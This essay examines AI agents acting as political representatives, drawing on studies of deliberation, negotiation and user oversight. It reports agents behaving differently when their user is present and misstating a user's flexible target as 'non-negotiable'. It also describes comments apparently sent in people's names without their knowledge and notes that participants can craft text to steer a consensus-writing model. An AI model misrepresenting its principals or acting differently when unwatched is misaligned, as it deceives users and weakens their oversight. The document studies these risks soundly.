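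The researchers then produced a list of five statements from those answers and showed it to another 100 people. They assigned 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible, and 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". With a simpler method, in which GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements, 78 said the same. The largest group the researchers found with a shared complaint had five members, too few to claim one of the five places. All five gave top marks to a statement in favour of criminalising abortion in all cases. The raters had not contributed opinions to the list, so the pilot tested how well it represented the public rather than its contributors.

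Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, point out that the guarantee breaks down when the model makes mistakes, and they prove a weaker one that loosens gradually as the mistakes grow. Under it, a group has a valid complaint only if it is *d* times as large as the original guarantee required and its members' assigned statements fall more than *b* rating levels short. Both *b* and *d* increase with the model's errors. However, the proof uses the worst-case error for any person and any statement, whereas Fish and colleagues measured an average. A model that misses by 0.93 levels on average may miss by three or four for some people, which would make the guarantee very weak on a seven-level scale.

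Fish and colleagues therefore recommend that, for important decisions, participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the list. The organisers would reject the list if these votes revealed a large enough group with a complaint. This check works if people cast the votes themselves, but if their agents vote for them, it depends on the same kind of prediction it is meant to test. Participants can also distort an AI-written consensus by submitting text crafted to steer the model that writes it.

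The method can serve a very large population. Fish and colleagues prove that, if people's preferences have some structure, the model needs to read the opinions of only a random sample to write each statement, and the sample does not have to grow with the population. But the council still has to choose among the five statements. It could learn from the list that a fifth of the town insists on the bus stop, and it would still have to decide whether to keep the stop.

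### Committees of agents

Anthis and colleagues suggest another way for very many agents to reach one decision. Small committees of agents would make proposals, which other committees would discuss and revise. The outcome would depend heavily on how the committees decide. If each committee had five agents, adopted a position by majority and sent one delegate with it to a committee at the next level, a million agents would need nine levels.

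Suppose that 20 per cent of the agents want to keep the bus stop, and that software forms the committees at random. Supporters of the bus stop have a majority in about 6 per cent of committees at the bottom level. Their position wins in about 0.2 per cent of committees at the second level and in almost none at the third. If the same people all liked one statement about the bus stop, there would be enough of them to entitle it to a place on a list of five. Committees that negotiate might keep the bus stop, since doing so would have little effect on everyone else, but the result would then depend on how well each agent argues.

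### What gives an agent more influence

The Schulze method counts each agent's ranking once, but discussions have no rule that gives agents equal weight. Anthis and colleagues measured how much an agent's behaviour matters in 5,947 deliberations about how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In each deliberation, agents representing simulated people took turns speaking, while a separate model drafted the budget and revised it as they argued. They measured influence as the similarity, on the 0 to 100 scale described earlier, between the final budget and the one the represented person wanted.

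The researchers randomly varied the length of each agent's messages, how cooperative it was, whether it used logic or personal stories, whether it stated the percentages its user wanted, when it spoke, and which of five companies' models it ran on. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated those percentages or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. The choice between logic and stories made no clear difference.

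A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations and five models from Google's Gemini family, found the same pattern. The table shows the size of the effects. The figures for length and cooperation are the average effect of a small change multiplied by the full range the researchers tested.

| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
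| States the percentages its user wants | 2.5 |
| Exaggerates those percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

When people had an agent in the group, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to what they wanted than when they had none. One point means that one per cent of the budget goes where the person wanted it. Longer messages alone could be worth more than half as much as having an agent at all. If the effects simply add up, a wordy, stubborn agent that gives numbers and speaks last gets its user nearly 11 points more than a brief, agreeable one that gives no numbers and speaks first.

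Some of this may be justified, since a person with strong and detailed views might reasonably want an agent that says more and concedes less. But anyone can tell an agent to be long-winded and stubborn, whether or not they care about the issue, and people who know that this works would gain at the expense of those who don't. In a survey accompanying the researchers' study with human participants, 80 per cent of respondents were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Exaggerating, however, gained no more than giving honest figures, and it gained less in the experiment with several companies' models.

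Discussions between people are unequal too. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that speaking time often depends on status and gender. Their agents each used an alias, which hid the user's status, and sent one message per round, so none could take more turns than the rest. A resident who would never speak up at a public hearing might do better through such an agent, though perhaps not as well as a neighbour who is good at writing instructions.

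### Better agents and better bargains

Richer people might also gain influence if they can afford more capable agents and those agents negotiate better. The best test with real people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. Agents then bargained on the employees' behalf for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the real goods under the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

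For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one of the two mixed markets and by Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

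Unlike Anthis and colleagues, Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The two results are compatible, because an effect of a few per cent that is easy to detect in thousands of simulated discussions could easily go undetected among 69 people. The tasks also differ in that a seller can walk away from a stubborn buyer, but a model that must write one budget for the whole group cannot leave anyone out.

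Other research suggests that the advantage of a stronger agent varies widely. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers in simulated consumer markets paid about 2 per cent more with weaker agents than with strong ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in bargaining between buyers and suppliers, the more capable model, GPT-5.2, got buyers a worse deal because it agreed to more even splits with the supplier.

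An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether its user is present. In the negotiations studied in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents made more aggressive opening offers with a user present. They made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 when the user was absent, and conceded less each time. They were also more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed demand. One user said a figure was a target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Such overstatement had almost no relation to the outcome. If political agents behave in the same way, people with time to supervise them will appear to hold firmer views than people who are busy.

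*Agentic Inequality* (2025) divides the problem into differences in access to agents, in their quality and in their number. A formal vote can limit each person to one agent, whose vote counts once however capable it is. But a better agent may still predict its user more accurately, write a more persuasive statement or strike a better compromise. In an open consultation, one person might also run hundreds of agents. The paper also points out that widely available agents could reduce existing inequality by doing tasks that used to require expensive expertise. A developer can already pay a planning consultant to attend every hearing, and even a mediocre agent might narrow the gap for a nurse who can't afford one.

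### Who designs the agents

Inequality between users matters less if whoever built the agents controls them all. In *Could AI replace politicians?*, the philosopher Ted Lechterman (2025) objects that under Hidalgo's plan, the experts who design the algorithms would become "de facto kingmakers". He thinks that since voting is probably the only legitimate way to give them such power, the plan might merely replace one form of representation with another.

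Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, also doubts that personal agents would make citizens more equal. He accepts that they might reduce some inequalities, but expects direct democracy of any kind to favour people with more education, free time or motivation. Elected politicians, by contrast, have to compete for everyone's approval, so in principle they are equally accountable to all their constituents. *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI* (Lechterman, 2023) adds that individual agents would reduce political accountability and widen the digital divide.

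Habermolt's comparison of methods suggests how much power designers have. Replacing the Schulze method with the Bradley–Terry model, while keeping the same rankings, changed the results very little. Changing one prompt from the standard version to one asking for a specific statement roughly doubled the specificity scores and lowered GPT's measure of support from 0.50 to 0.26. Few voters would think to ask about the wording of a prompt, even though they could debate the voting rule in public.

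Elections have designers too, including the officials who draw districts and word referendum questions. In many countries, citizens don't elect these officials directly but accept their power because laws limit it, the officials publish their decisions, and courts can overturn them. Designers of agents could work under similar rules. Lechterman's objection is therefore strongest against agents whose prompts, training and commercial incentives are secret.

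Hidalgo's answer, competition between providers, works only if users can tell when a provider serves them badly. In Anthropic's experiment, most people could not, even though they saw what every version of their agent had bought and sold. A user will find it even harder to judge whether her agent got her the best available wording in a housing policy. Competition also does nothing about the software that combines the agents' positions, because everyone in a town has to use the same software even if a dozen companies offer agents.

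Another reply is to let users control their own agents. Anthis and colleagues mention proposals for "agent advocates" that would be committed to one person, as a lawyer is, and help people resist powerful platforms. Running one's own agent, as some people on Habermolt do, makes a user less dependent on the organiser, but people with more money or technical skill can run better agents than everyone else. It also may not bring more independent opinions, since the opinions of user-run agents on Habermolt were as alike as those of the other agents.

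Speaking budgets would reduce some of the inequality. Anthis and colleagues suggest, for example, letting each agent speak up to ten times, whenever it chooses, though nobody has tested how this would affect the results. A word limit would remove the advantage of long messages, and a random speaking order would share out the advantage of going last. An agent could still gain by refusing to compromise. To prevent that, the organisers would have to control how agents argue, but then a user who won't compromise could not have an agent that says so.

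Everyone could also use one common model, which would make users more equal than separate agents do, but more dependent on one company. In the Gemini experiment, the gap between the most and least influential models was small, and a single model would remove it. But length, stubbornness, numbers and speaking order still had effects, so agents would not be equal unless they also had common instructions. A common model would also give all the agents the same blind spots and put its provider in the position that Lechterman warns about.

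*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents in commerce, though it suggests there is no easy solution. One is a basic service for everybody, and the other is a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work for buying a bicycle, but a town cannot sort strong and weak agents into separate councils when a single decision binds everyone. A basic service fits politics better. The town could provide a free agent of reasonable quality, let residents replace it with their own, limit how much any agent may say, and settle the final text by equal votes. Someone would still have to choose the free agent and set the limits, and residents would probably want to elect that person.

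## Whether people check and correct their agents

If a town elected the person who sets the rules for agents, voters could hold that person to account, but each resident would still have to supervise her own agent. The fifth premise of the case for AI representatives is that a user can correct her agent, but that ability does little for accuracy unless she uses it.

### What keeps a politician in check

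A councillor gets her authority from an election and loses it after a few years unless she wins again. She votes in public, and her opponents study her voting record because they gain from exposing her failures. Voters who hear about those failures can remove her.

A personal agent has several of these features. Its user gives it a mandate when she sets it up. This mandate may be very general, since Habermolt users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents join, but councillors also vote on questions that nobody raised at the election. The user has a record of what the agent did, and she can dismiss it immediately instead of waiting for the next election.

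The nurse's agent has no opponents, however, so nobody gains from proving that it misrepresented her, and her neighbours don't know her views well enough to notice. Voters share a representative, so they can leave most of the checking to others. If a councillor casts 500 votes a year and each takes three minutes to check, one reporter can check them all in 25 hours and publish the results for everybody. If each of 10,000 residents has an agent that takes 500 actions a year, checking them all at the same rate takes 250,000 hours, and one resident's findings are of little use to the others.

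### How often Habermolt's users made corrections

Users of Habermolt can edit everything their agents produce, but Low and colleagues found that only eight of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Of the opinions themselves, 82 per cent had never changed. The share that had changed, 18 per cent, is higher than the share of users who had revised one, perhaps because those users' agents submitted many opinions or because agents can also update opinions by themselves.

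A low revision rate could mean that the agents were right, that users never looked, or that users lost interest in the site. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. In the survey experiments by Park and colleagues, even the best-informed simulations disagreed with their human counterparts on about a quarter of questions, so Habermolt's agents are unlikely to have been right nearly all the time. But the questions in those experiments were different, and Habermolt's agents are supposed to join only the deliberations for which they know enough.

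Low and Duys designed revision as an afterthought but came to think it was the part they should care about most. They blame the low stakes for the lack of checking. If they are right, users might check more often when their agents' votes count, though few investors took up the real votes offered in Vanguard's pilot.

There is even less information about what users correct. Low and colleagues examined 48 actions over 22 days in which 13 users approved, edited or asked for changes to their agents' work. They also recorded 12 complaints in which users explained what was wrong with an opinion. Nine ended with a saved revision and three with the user giving up. About half of the complaints followed a single email for which the researchers had picked out actions likely to misrepresent people, so users would probably complain less often without prompting.

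Some users thought their agents had put things too strongly. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted an opinion to recognise a second position. One user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." The complaints about overstatement and one-sidedness are consistent with Habermolt's instructions, which forbid agents to hedge or present both sides.

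Users who noticed a mistake did not always get it fixed. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent's rewrite conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion about world government, and the user abandoned the revision. Two of the nine saved revisions contained substantial passages that users had written themselves.

When users did make corrections, most of these updated the profile, which could improve the agent's later opinions, but they did not change opinions the agent had already given in similar deliberations. If the nurse tells her agent in May that she wants fewer parking spaces, the opinions it gave in March and April will still be in favor of more unless she finds and edits each one. This takes longer the more opinions the agent has given for her.

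Habermolt also cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a misrepresentation from one who has changed her mind. If the agent misunderstood the nurse, the opinions it wrote in March were false at the time and need correcting. If she changed her mind after reading the group's statement, they were accurate when written, and she may be content to leave them as a record. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which applies. The answers would also help show how often agents are wrong rather than out of date.

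A binding decision would add a deadline for corrections. Habermolt can leave a deliberation open indefinitely, but a council that has approved the flats and signed the contracts cannot reopen the vote whenever a resident corrects her agent. For such decisions, the agent would have to show its user the vote before the vote counts.

### What two and a half hours of checking can find

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a year and 100 of them are wrong. Its user needs three minutes to review each action and corrects every error she sees. The table compares checking actions at random with checking actions picked by a warning system, when 60 per cent of the picked actions are wrong.

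| Actions reviewed | Time | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 100 |
| 50 at random | 2.5 hours | 10 | 90 |
| 50 chosen by the warning system | 2.5 hours | 30 | 70 |
| All 500 | 25 hours | 100 | 0 |

Habermolt's weekly email would prompt about 50 reviews a year if the user opened every one. Random checks raise the share of correct actions from 80 to 82 per cent, and the warning system raises it to 86 per cent. Three minutes per review is optimistic if the user has not thought about the question before. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews take more than eight hours.

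The agent still saves her a lot of time, because studying all 500 questions herself at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. But she still doesn't have enough time to check all the agent's positions, and even with good warnings, 70 false ones remain in her name.

### Remedies and what they require

If the agent could pick out the same 50 risky actions before taking them, it could ask its user first. This would take about as long as reviewing them afterwards and would prevent 30 errors instead of repairing them. The agent would need to estimate its own uncertainty, which current models can do only in part, as Park and colleagues' test of their model's probabilities showed.

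Even an agent that recognises gaps in its information can be confident about something it recorded wrongly. Suppose the nurse said she opposes tall buildings next to the playground, and the agent wrote down that she opposes tall buildings. It would then have no reason to ask her about a tower beside the motorway. Low and colleagues suggest using interviews to look for gaps in the profile and conflicts with what the user said before, which might reveal such mistakes early.

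A warning system needs information that the agent did not use. Habermolt's system lacks this because it relies on the same profile as the agent. Comparing the agent's actions with the original interview would catch the mistake about tall buildings, but it would not reveal a concern the nurse never mentioned. Low and colleagues also propose more frequent alerts, including prompts when users are already on the site. These make checking easier, though people may start to ignore them if most are false alarms.

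Any warning system also misses some errors, and a user who reviews only what it flags will never see them. She could instead use 10 of her 50 reviews on randomly chosen actions. She would then find about 26 errors instead of 30, but they would include some the system had missed. Ten checks are too few to learn much about one agent. But if a thousand users did the same, their 10,000 checks would be enough to estimate the error rate of unflagged actions to within about one percentage point.

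An independent auditor could use such checks to publish error rates for each company's agents, which would provide some of the scrutiny that politicians get from journalists and opponents. The audit would need answers from randomly chosen users, who would have to give their own view before seeing the agent's. If only enthusiasts reply, the published error rate could be badly wrong.

Corrections would also fix more errors if each one could repair several actions. Low and colleagues recommend replacing the free-text profile with separate entries, so that users can edit each one and see which opinions it shaped. Suppose 20 mistakes in a profile each caused five of the 100 errors. A random review of 50 actions would find errors caused by about eight of those mistakes. If correcting a mistake repaired everything it had caused, the review would fix about 41 errors instead of 10. The software would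 have to record reliably which entries the agent used, which is difficult when a language model reads the whole profile at once.

Another remedy is a mandate that expires, say after a year, unless the user renews it. Clicking "renew" would be weak evidence that she still approves of the agent, so it could first ask her to judge a few of its recent actions. Most people might let their mandates lapse. If only the people who revised an opinion on Habermolt renewed theirs, 83 of the 91 would lose their agents, probably including many of the busy people who had most to gain from one. However, the town would at least know how many people still supported the result.

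### Whether silence counts as consent

Critics can object that a user who never responds has not approved what her agent did. Low and Duys accept the related worry that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them.

Silence does provide some evidence of approval, but how much depends on how often people look. Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong and *v* the share that the user reviews, chosen at random. If she corrects every error she sees, the chance that an uncorrected action is wrong is

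*e*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *ev*)

Suppose an agent gets 20 per cent of its actions wrong, and its user reviews 10 per cent of them and corrects every error she finds. The chance that an uncorrected action is wrong is then 0.18/0.98, or 18.4 per cent. This is barely below the original 20 per cent, so her silence is very weak evidence that the agent acted correctly. If she reviews 90 per cent, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. A platform that wants to rely on silence therefore has to know how many actions its users have read.

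Most voters do not monitor politicians either, and their representatives still have authority over them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that users read everything. But inattentive voters benefit from the people who do pay attention, and politicians who expect scrutiny have a reason to behave well even when they don't receive it. Without audits or something similar, no one monitors an inattentive user's agent.

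Low and Duys also defend agents on the grounds that many people would otherwise have no say. An unchecked agent may well be better than that if the council wants only advice and treats the agent's comment as unconfirmed. A vote that could decide whether the flats are built needs stronger evidence of consent, such as the user's confirmation of that vote or a recent instruction that clearly covers it.

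### Comments in the names of people who did not send them

In June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area received comments in the names of people who said that, unlike the nurse, they had not appointed anyone to comment for them. Its board was considering rules that would encourage households to replace gas heaters with electric ones. More than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules, whereas most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

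The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times report reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. A public affairs consultant had hired the company. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the authority's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. One email thanked the authority's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

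The authority called its check inconclusive. The share of the 172 people who knew nothing about the emails could be anywhere from under 2 per cent, if the other 167 had all sent theirs, to almost 99 per cent, if none of them had. An audit of personal agents would face the same difficulty if most users ignored it.

AI's contribution is also uncertain. CiviClick's founder confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign, and the consultant said he had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the emails did not necessarily decide it. A federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and some residents at the meeting objected to the cost.

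A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a business group paid for at least 85 comments about a rule on gas water heaters, which were sent by a software company that uses AI. According to Takemura, ten people whose names appeared on comments in a Bay Area campaign said they had not sent any.

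Such comments lack authorisation even when they are accurate. Someone who knew nothing about their letter may have hated the heater rules and agreed with every word, but still had no chance to refuse, add a condition or withdraw it. The letter is a citizen simulation signed with a real person's name. A public body that counts such letters as participation will record a large increase in scale, even though some of the people counted don't know that letters were sent in their names.

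People can do all this without AI. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) describes the state attorney general's analysis of 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for a data centre. About 60 per cent were copies of the same letter in favour of the permit. Another 4,700, mostly against, came from 17 internet addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised them. An Albuquerque councillor complained in KRWG's *NMDOJ to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments* (2026) that someone had used her name to support the project, which she believes is harmful.

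Repeated wording can help officials decide which letters to check for fraud, though it isn't proof, because people often choose to send a form letter. AI can remove this clue by writing every letter differently, so officials would have to verify the senders. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, points out that elections already do this, since each voter registers and each vote counts once. A town could similarly accept comments only from agents that residents had registered.

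In September 2026, California enacted a law that makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment, request records or speak at meetings. People may still use agents for their own participation if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

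Under this law, the nurse could probably have her agent comment on the flats. An agent that sent 500 comments a year in her name might well break the limit, even if she had approved every one. The law protects agencies from floods of comments partly by restricting the scale that personal agents are meant to provide. It is also unclear whether a comment she never saw would count as her own participation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud.

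### What an accurate profile reveals

Registration, stored interviews and audits would make agents easier to supervise, but they all involve keeping more information about users. The nurse's profile contains her working hours, her rent and her son's situation. It may also record that she would accept the flats even without the bus stop. A developer who read this would know he didn't have to offer to keep the stop. Anyone with the profile could also predict her answers to questions nobody has asked her and choose the arguments most likely to sway her.

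Users cannot be sure who will hold this information in future. Character.AI, a chatbot company, planned to auction its platform in December 2026, together with private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to users registered as minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). These users had not appointed political representatives, but a company that stores political profiles could also fail or change hands.

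Keeping the profile and the model on the user's device would reduce this risk, but someone who read several hundred of the opinions the nurse's agent submitted could still reconstruct much of her profile. The town could let agents use a different alias in each deliberation, but it would then need a credential that proves an agent belongs to a resident, and that the resident has only one agent, without revealing who she is.

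Politicians usually vote in public so that others can hold them to account, while citizens vote in secret so that nobody can bribe or threaten them. An agent that votes for a citizen needs to give her a record she can check, but her landlord could demand to see the same record. Estonia reduces a similar risk in its online elections by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote. A citizen could likewise be allowed to overrule her agent privately before the count, as long as the record she can show to others does not reveal whether she did.

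## What is lost when the person is absent

Suppose the nurse's agent predicts her opinions perfectly, keeps them secret and passes every audit. On Tuesday evening she is still at the hospital, and the hearing about the flats goes ahead without her. The sixth premise of the case for AI representatives is that nothing important is lost by her absence. Critics doubt this for three main reasons. Taking part in politics may make people better citizens, discussion may change what they want, and they may have reason to want public decisions to come from their own actions. Making the agent more accurate would not answer any of these objections. It might even strengthen the first, because people with good agents have less reason to attend.

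### Politics as training

The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes two purposes of civic life. Aggregation turns people's preferences into decisions, while formation makes participants better at governing themselves. The essay's main example is Athens in the fourth century BCE, where about 30,000 men had full political rights and the Assembly met about forty times a year. A Council of 500, drawn by lot each year, set the agenda, and most citizens served on it at some point. A few professional administrators could have decided things much faster. The essay explains the slower arrangement through Aristotle's idea of *hexis*, a settled state of character acquired by repeated action. People become citizens by ruling and being ruled in turn, just as they become just by doing just acts.

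Mill thought that even occasional public duties had this effect, because they require a person "to weigh interests not his own". Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who travelled through America in the 1830s, admitted that juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, but he defended them because they teach jurors to take responsibility. He also feared a mild government that would look after people so well that they lost the ability to run their own affairs. A perfect personal agent could have a similar effect. The essay adds that practice also improves decisions, because citizens who regularly revise their opinions with other people become better judges of political questions. If so, an agent might represent its user accurately every year while her opinions got worse for lack of practice.

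The main reply is that most people are already absent. Citizens made up only 10 to 12 per cent of Athens' residents, and about four-fifths of eligible voters stayed away from the Vermont town meetings. The Cosmos Institute itself concedes that modern representative government has largely stopped forming citizens. Without an agent, the nurse would still have been at work on Tuesday and would have learned nothing from the hearing.

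This reply is weaker for people who do attend. Suppose 200 residents of a town of 10,000 come to hearings. Three thousand residents then appoint agents, including 100 of the regulars, who stop coming. The agents give a voice to 2,900 people who had none, while 100 people lose their practice in taking part. That loss may be larger than it looks, because the 100 may include the town's future councillors and campaigners. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that political visionaries come up with new proposals only because they take part in public life. Agents that work from existing preferences would not replace these visionaries.

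The benefit of this practice is also uncertain. The essay relies on history and philosophy and does not measure what participation does to people. Its own example is awkward, because the experienced citizens of the Athenian Assembly voted to slaughter the population of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. According to the historian Thucydides, they regretted the decision overnight, debated it again the next day and narrowly reversed it.

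The Cosmos Institute advises against trying to build AI that forms citizens, because people learn from sharing responsibility with others whose lives are bound up with theirs. But it accepts tools that make taking part easier, such as one that puts a planning document into plain language. A personal agent could also make taking part easier. If the council holds twelve hearings a year, it could tell the nurse which one is most worth swapping a shift for.

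### Discussion that changes minds

An agent that had learned an Athenian's opinion on the first day of the Mytilene debate would have voted for the massacre again on the second. Lechterman makes a general version of this objection to Hidalgo's plan. Many democratic theorists think that people can fully develop and test their preferences only by exchanging reasons in public. Discussion helps them separate impulses and prejudices from what they want on reflection. On this view, even a perfect report of what someone thought beforehand can't replace their taking part in the discussion.

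Systems that extrapolate from an initial survey treat preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali think designers could solve this part of the problem by consulting the user several times, but she would still have no chance to change her mind by engaging with people who disagree with her. They consider such engagement valuable in itself, as well as useful for finding compromises. Suppose the retired teacher tells the hearing that a tall building would leave the playground in shadow all winter. If the nurse is there, she may come to favour a lower building, and he may learn why a bus at five in the morning matters to her. Their agents can exchange the same information, but the neighbours will understand each other no better in the next dispute.

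Meetings also bring out facts that nobody thought to tell an agent. A resident who hears the developer describe the car park as dry may remember the winter when it flooded. Her agent would know about the flood only if its interview with her had happened to cover drainage.

Agents can make up for some of this by passing on arguments from the hearing before the council votes. But the more of these arguments the nurse considers, the less time her agent saves her. Even without agents, there is often no good discussion, since most people at the Vermont meetings stayed silent and an election requires no discussion. Lazar and Manuali remark that voters' unwillingness to spend so much time on deliberative democracy holds it back more than a shortage of facilitators does. They mean to play down the value of AI facilitators, but their point also supports using agents, which don't need voters to spend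 that much time.

### Decisions of one's own

The remaining objection would apply even if agents kept up with every change in people's views. Lechterman reports that some philosophers value democracy because it lets people see their social world as their own work. People may reasonably feel alienated from policies that do not come from their own agency, even policies that suit them. Lazar and Manuali similarly conclude that people have "participatory reasons" to engage in politics themselves. They add that AI political representatives seem a bad idea on first principles.

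Lechterman discusses alienation in connection with an AI that governs by its own judgement. The objection applies less clearly to a personal agent, because its user instructs it and can dismiss it. If the nurse tells her agent to insist on the bus stop and the council then keeps the stop, the decision results partly from something she did. That is much harder to say of a deliberation her agent joined without her knowledge. The objection is therefore strongest where agents add most to scale, in the many decisions their users would never have heard of.

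It is also unclear how much this kind of authorship is worth. Lechterman thinks many people might give it up if doing so greatly reduced injustice. Most citizens already have little of it, since someone who cast one of ten million votes can hardly regard a new pension law as her own work. Even Lazar and Manuali accept that faithful agents might provide some of the benefits of participatory democracy with no more effort than representative democracy requires, and they call the experiment worth running.

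For all three objections, then, the fair comparison is often between an agent and no voice. But absence is partly a result of how institutions work. The nurse could attend if the council moved its hearings to Saturdays, and a council that already receives comments from her agent has less reason to move them. An agent can also weaken her position if it represents her badly. Without an agent, she can complain that nobody consulted her, but once it has submitted a comment, she is on record as having taken part. The case for agents is strongest for people who would still be absent even if the institution made every change it could afford.

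### What 746 people preferred

Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about being absent in this way. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order. Each process covered a randomly chosen AI policy topic, such as deepfakes or privacy, and ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

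In "direct discussion", participants typed their own messages in a conversation with four AI agents, each playing an invented person. In "pluralistic agents", an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the same kind of conversation. In "single AI", one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, taking the other views from four mock interviews.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 on average when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. The researchers also used two other measures of satisfaction and one of fairness. The table shows how many standard deviations the other two processes scored above the single AI, and how much of the advantage of speaking for oneself remained with agents.

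| Measure | Speaking for oneself | Having an agent | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues' main result for satisfaction is 68 per cent, but this is the most favourable of the three measures. The result for fairness is stronger, since the difference between speaking for oneself and having an agent was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations). If speaking for oneself seemed fairer at all, the difference was small.

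Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Absence seems to have reduced the change by only about a tenth, but the real loss may be larger for two reasons. First, people often answer differently when asked the same thing twice, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice without a discussion. If inconsistency accounted for roughly 10 points of each figure, the discussions themselves would have moved people by 5.4 and 3.9 points, and absence would have reduced their effect by more than a quarter. Second, people with agents were apparently following the discussions, since they rated their satisfaction three times during the process and some commented on how their agents had argued. A user who is at work while her agent speaks would hear none of the arguments.

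The larger limitation is that all the other discussants were AI agents. Participants who spoke for themselves were typing to software, and nobody met a fellow citizen in any of the processes. The experiment therefore cannot test whether people learn to govern themselves by working with others, or whether meeting opponents makes them readier to compromise. When the researchers asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but participants had to imagine the human discussion. In a real one, some might have enjoyed the company and others disliked the arguments. One participant praised the agents for avoiding "harsh debating".

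The experiment provides some evidence for the argument about agency. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their judgements of accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between having an agent and speaking for themselves. This fits the idea that people value taking part for its own sake, though they may just have enjoyed speaking more. One person reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. People with less cooperative agents were more likely than average to prefer having an agent to speaking for themselves.

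### Mediators that keep people present

AI mediation avoids some of these losses because people still take part themselves. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

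Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts possible group statements, for example 32. Another model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The software converts these predictions into one ranking per person and combines the rankings, for instance by the Schulze method. Participants then see one or more of the top drafts and rank them if there are several. They criticise the winner, the software writes and ranks new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the group chooses again.

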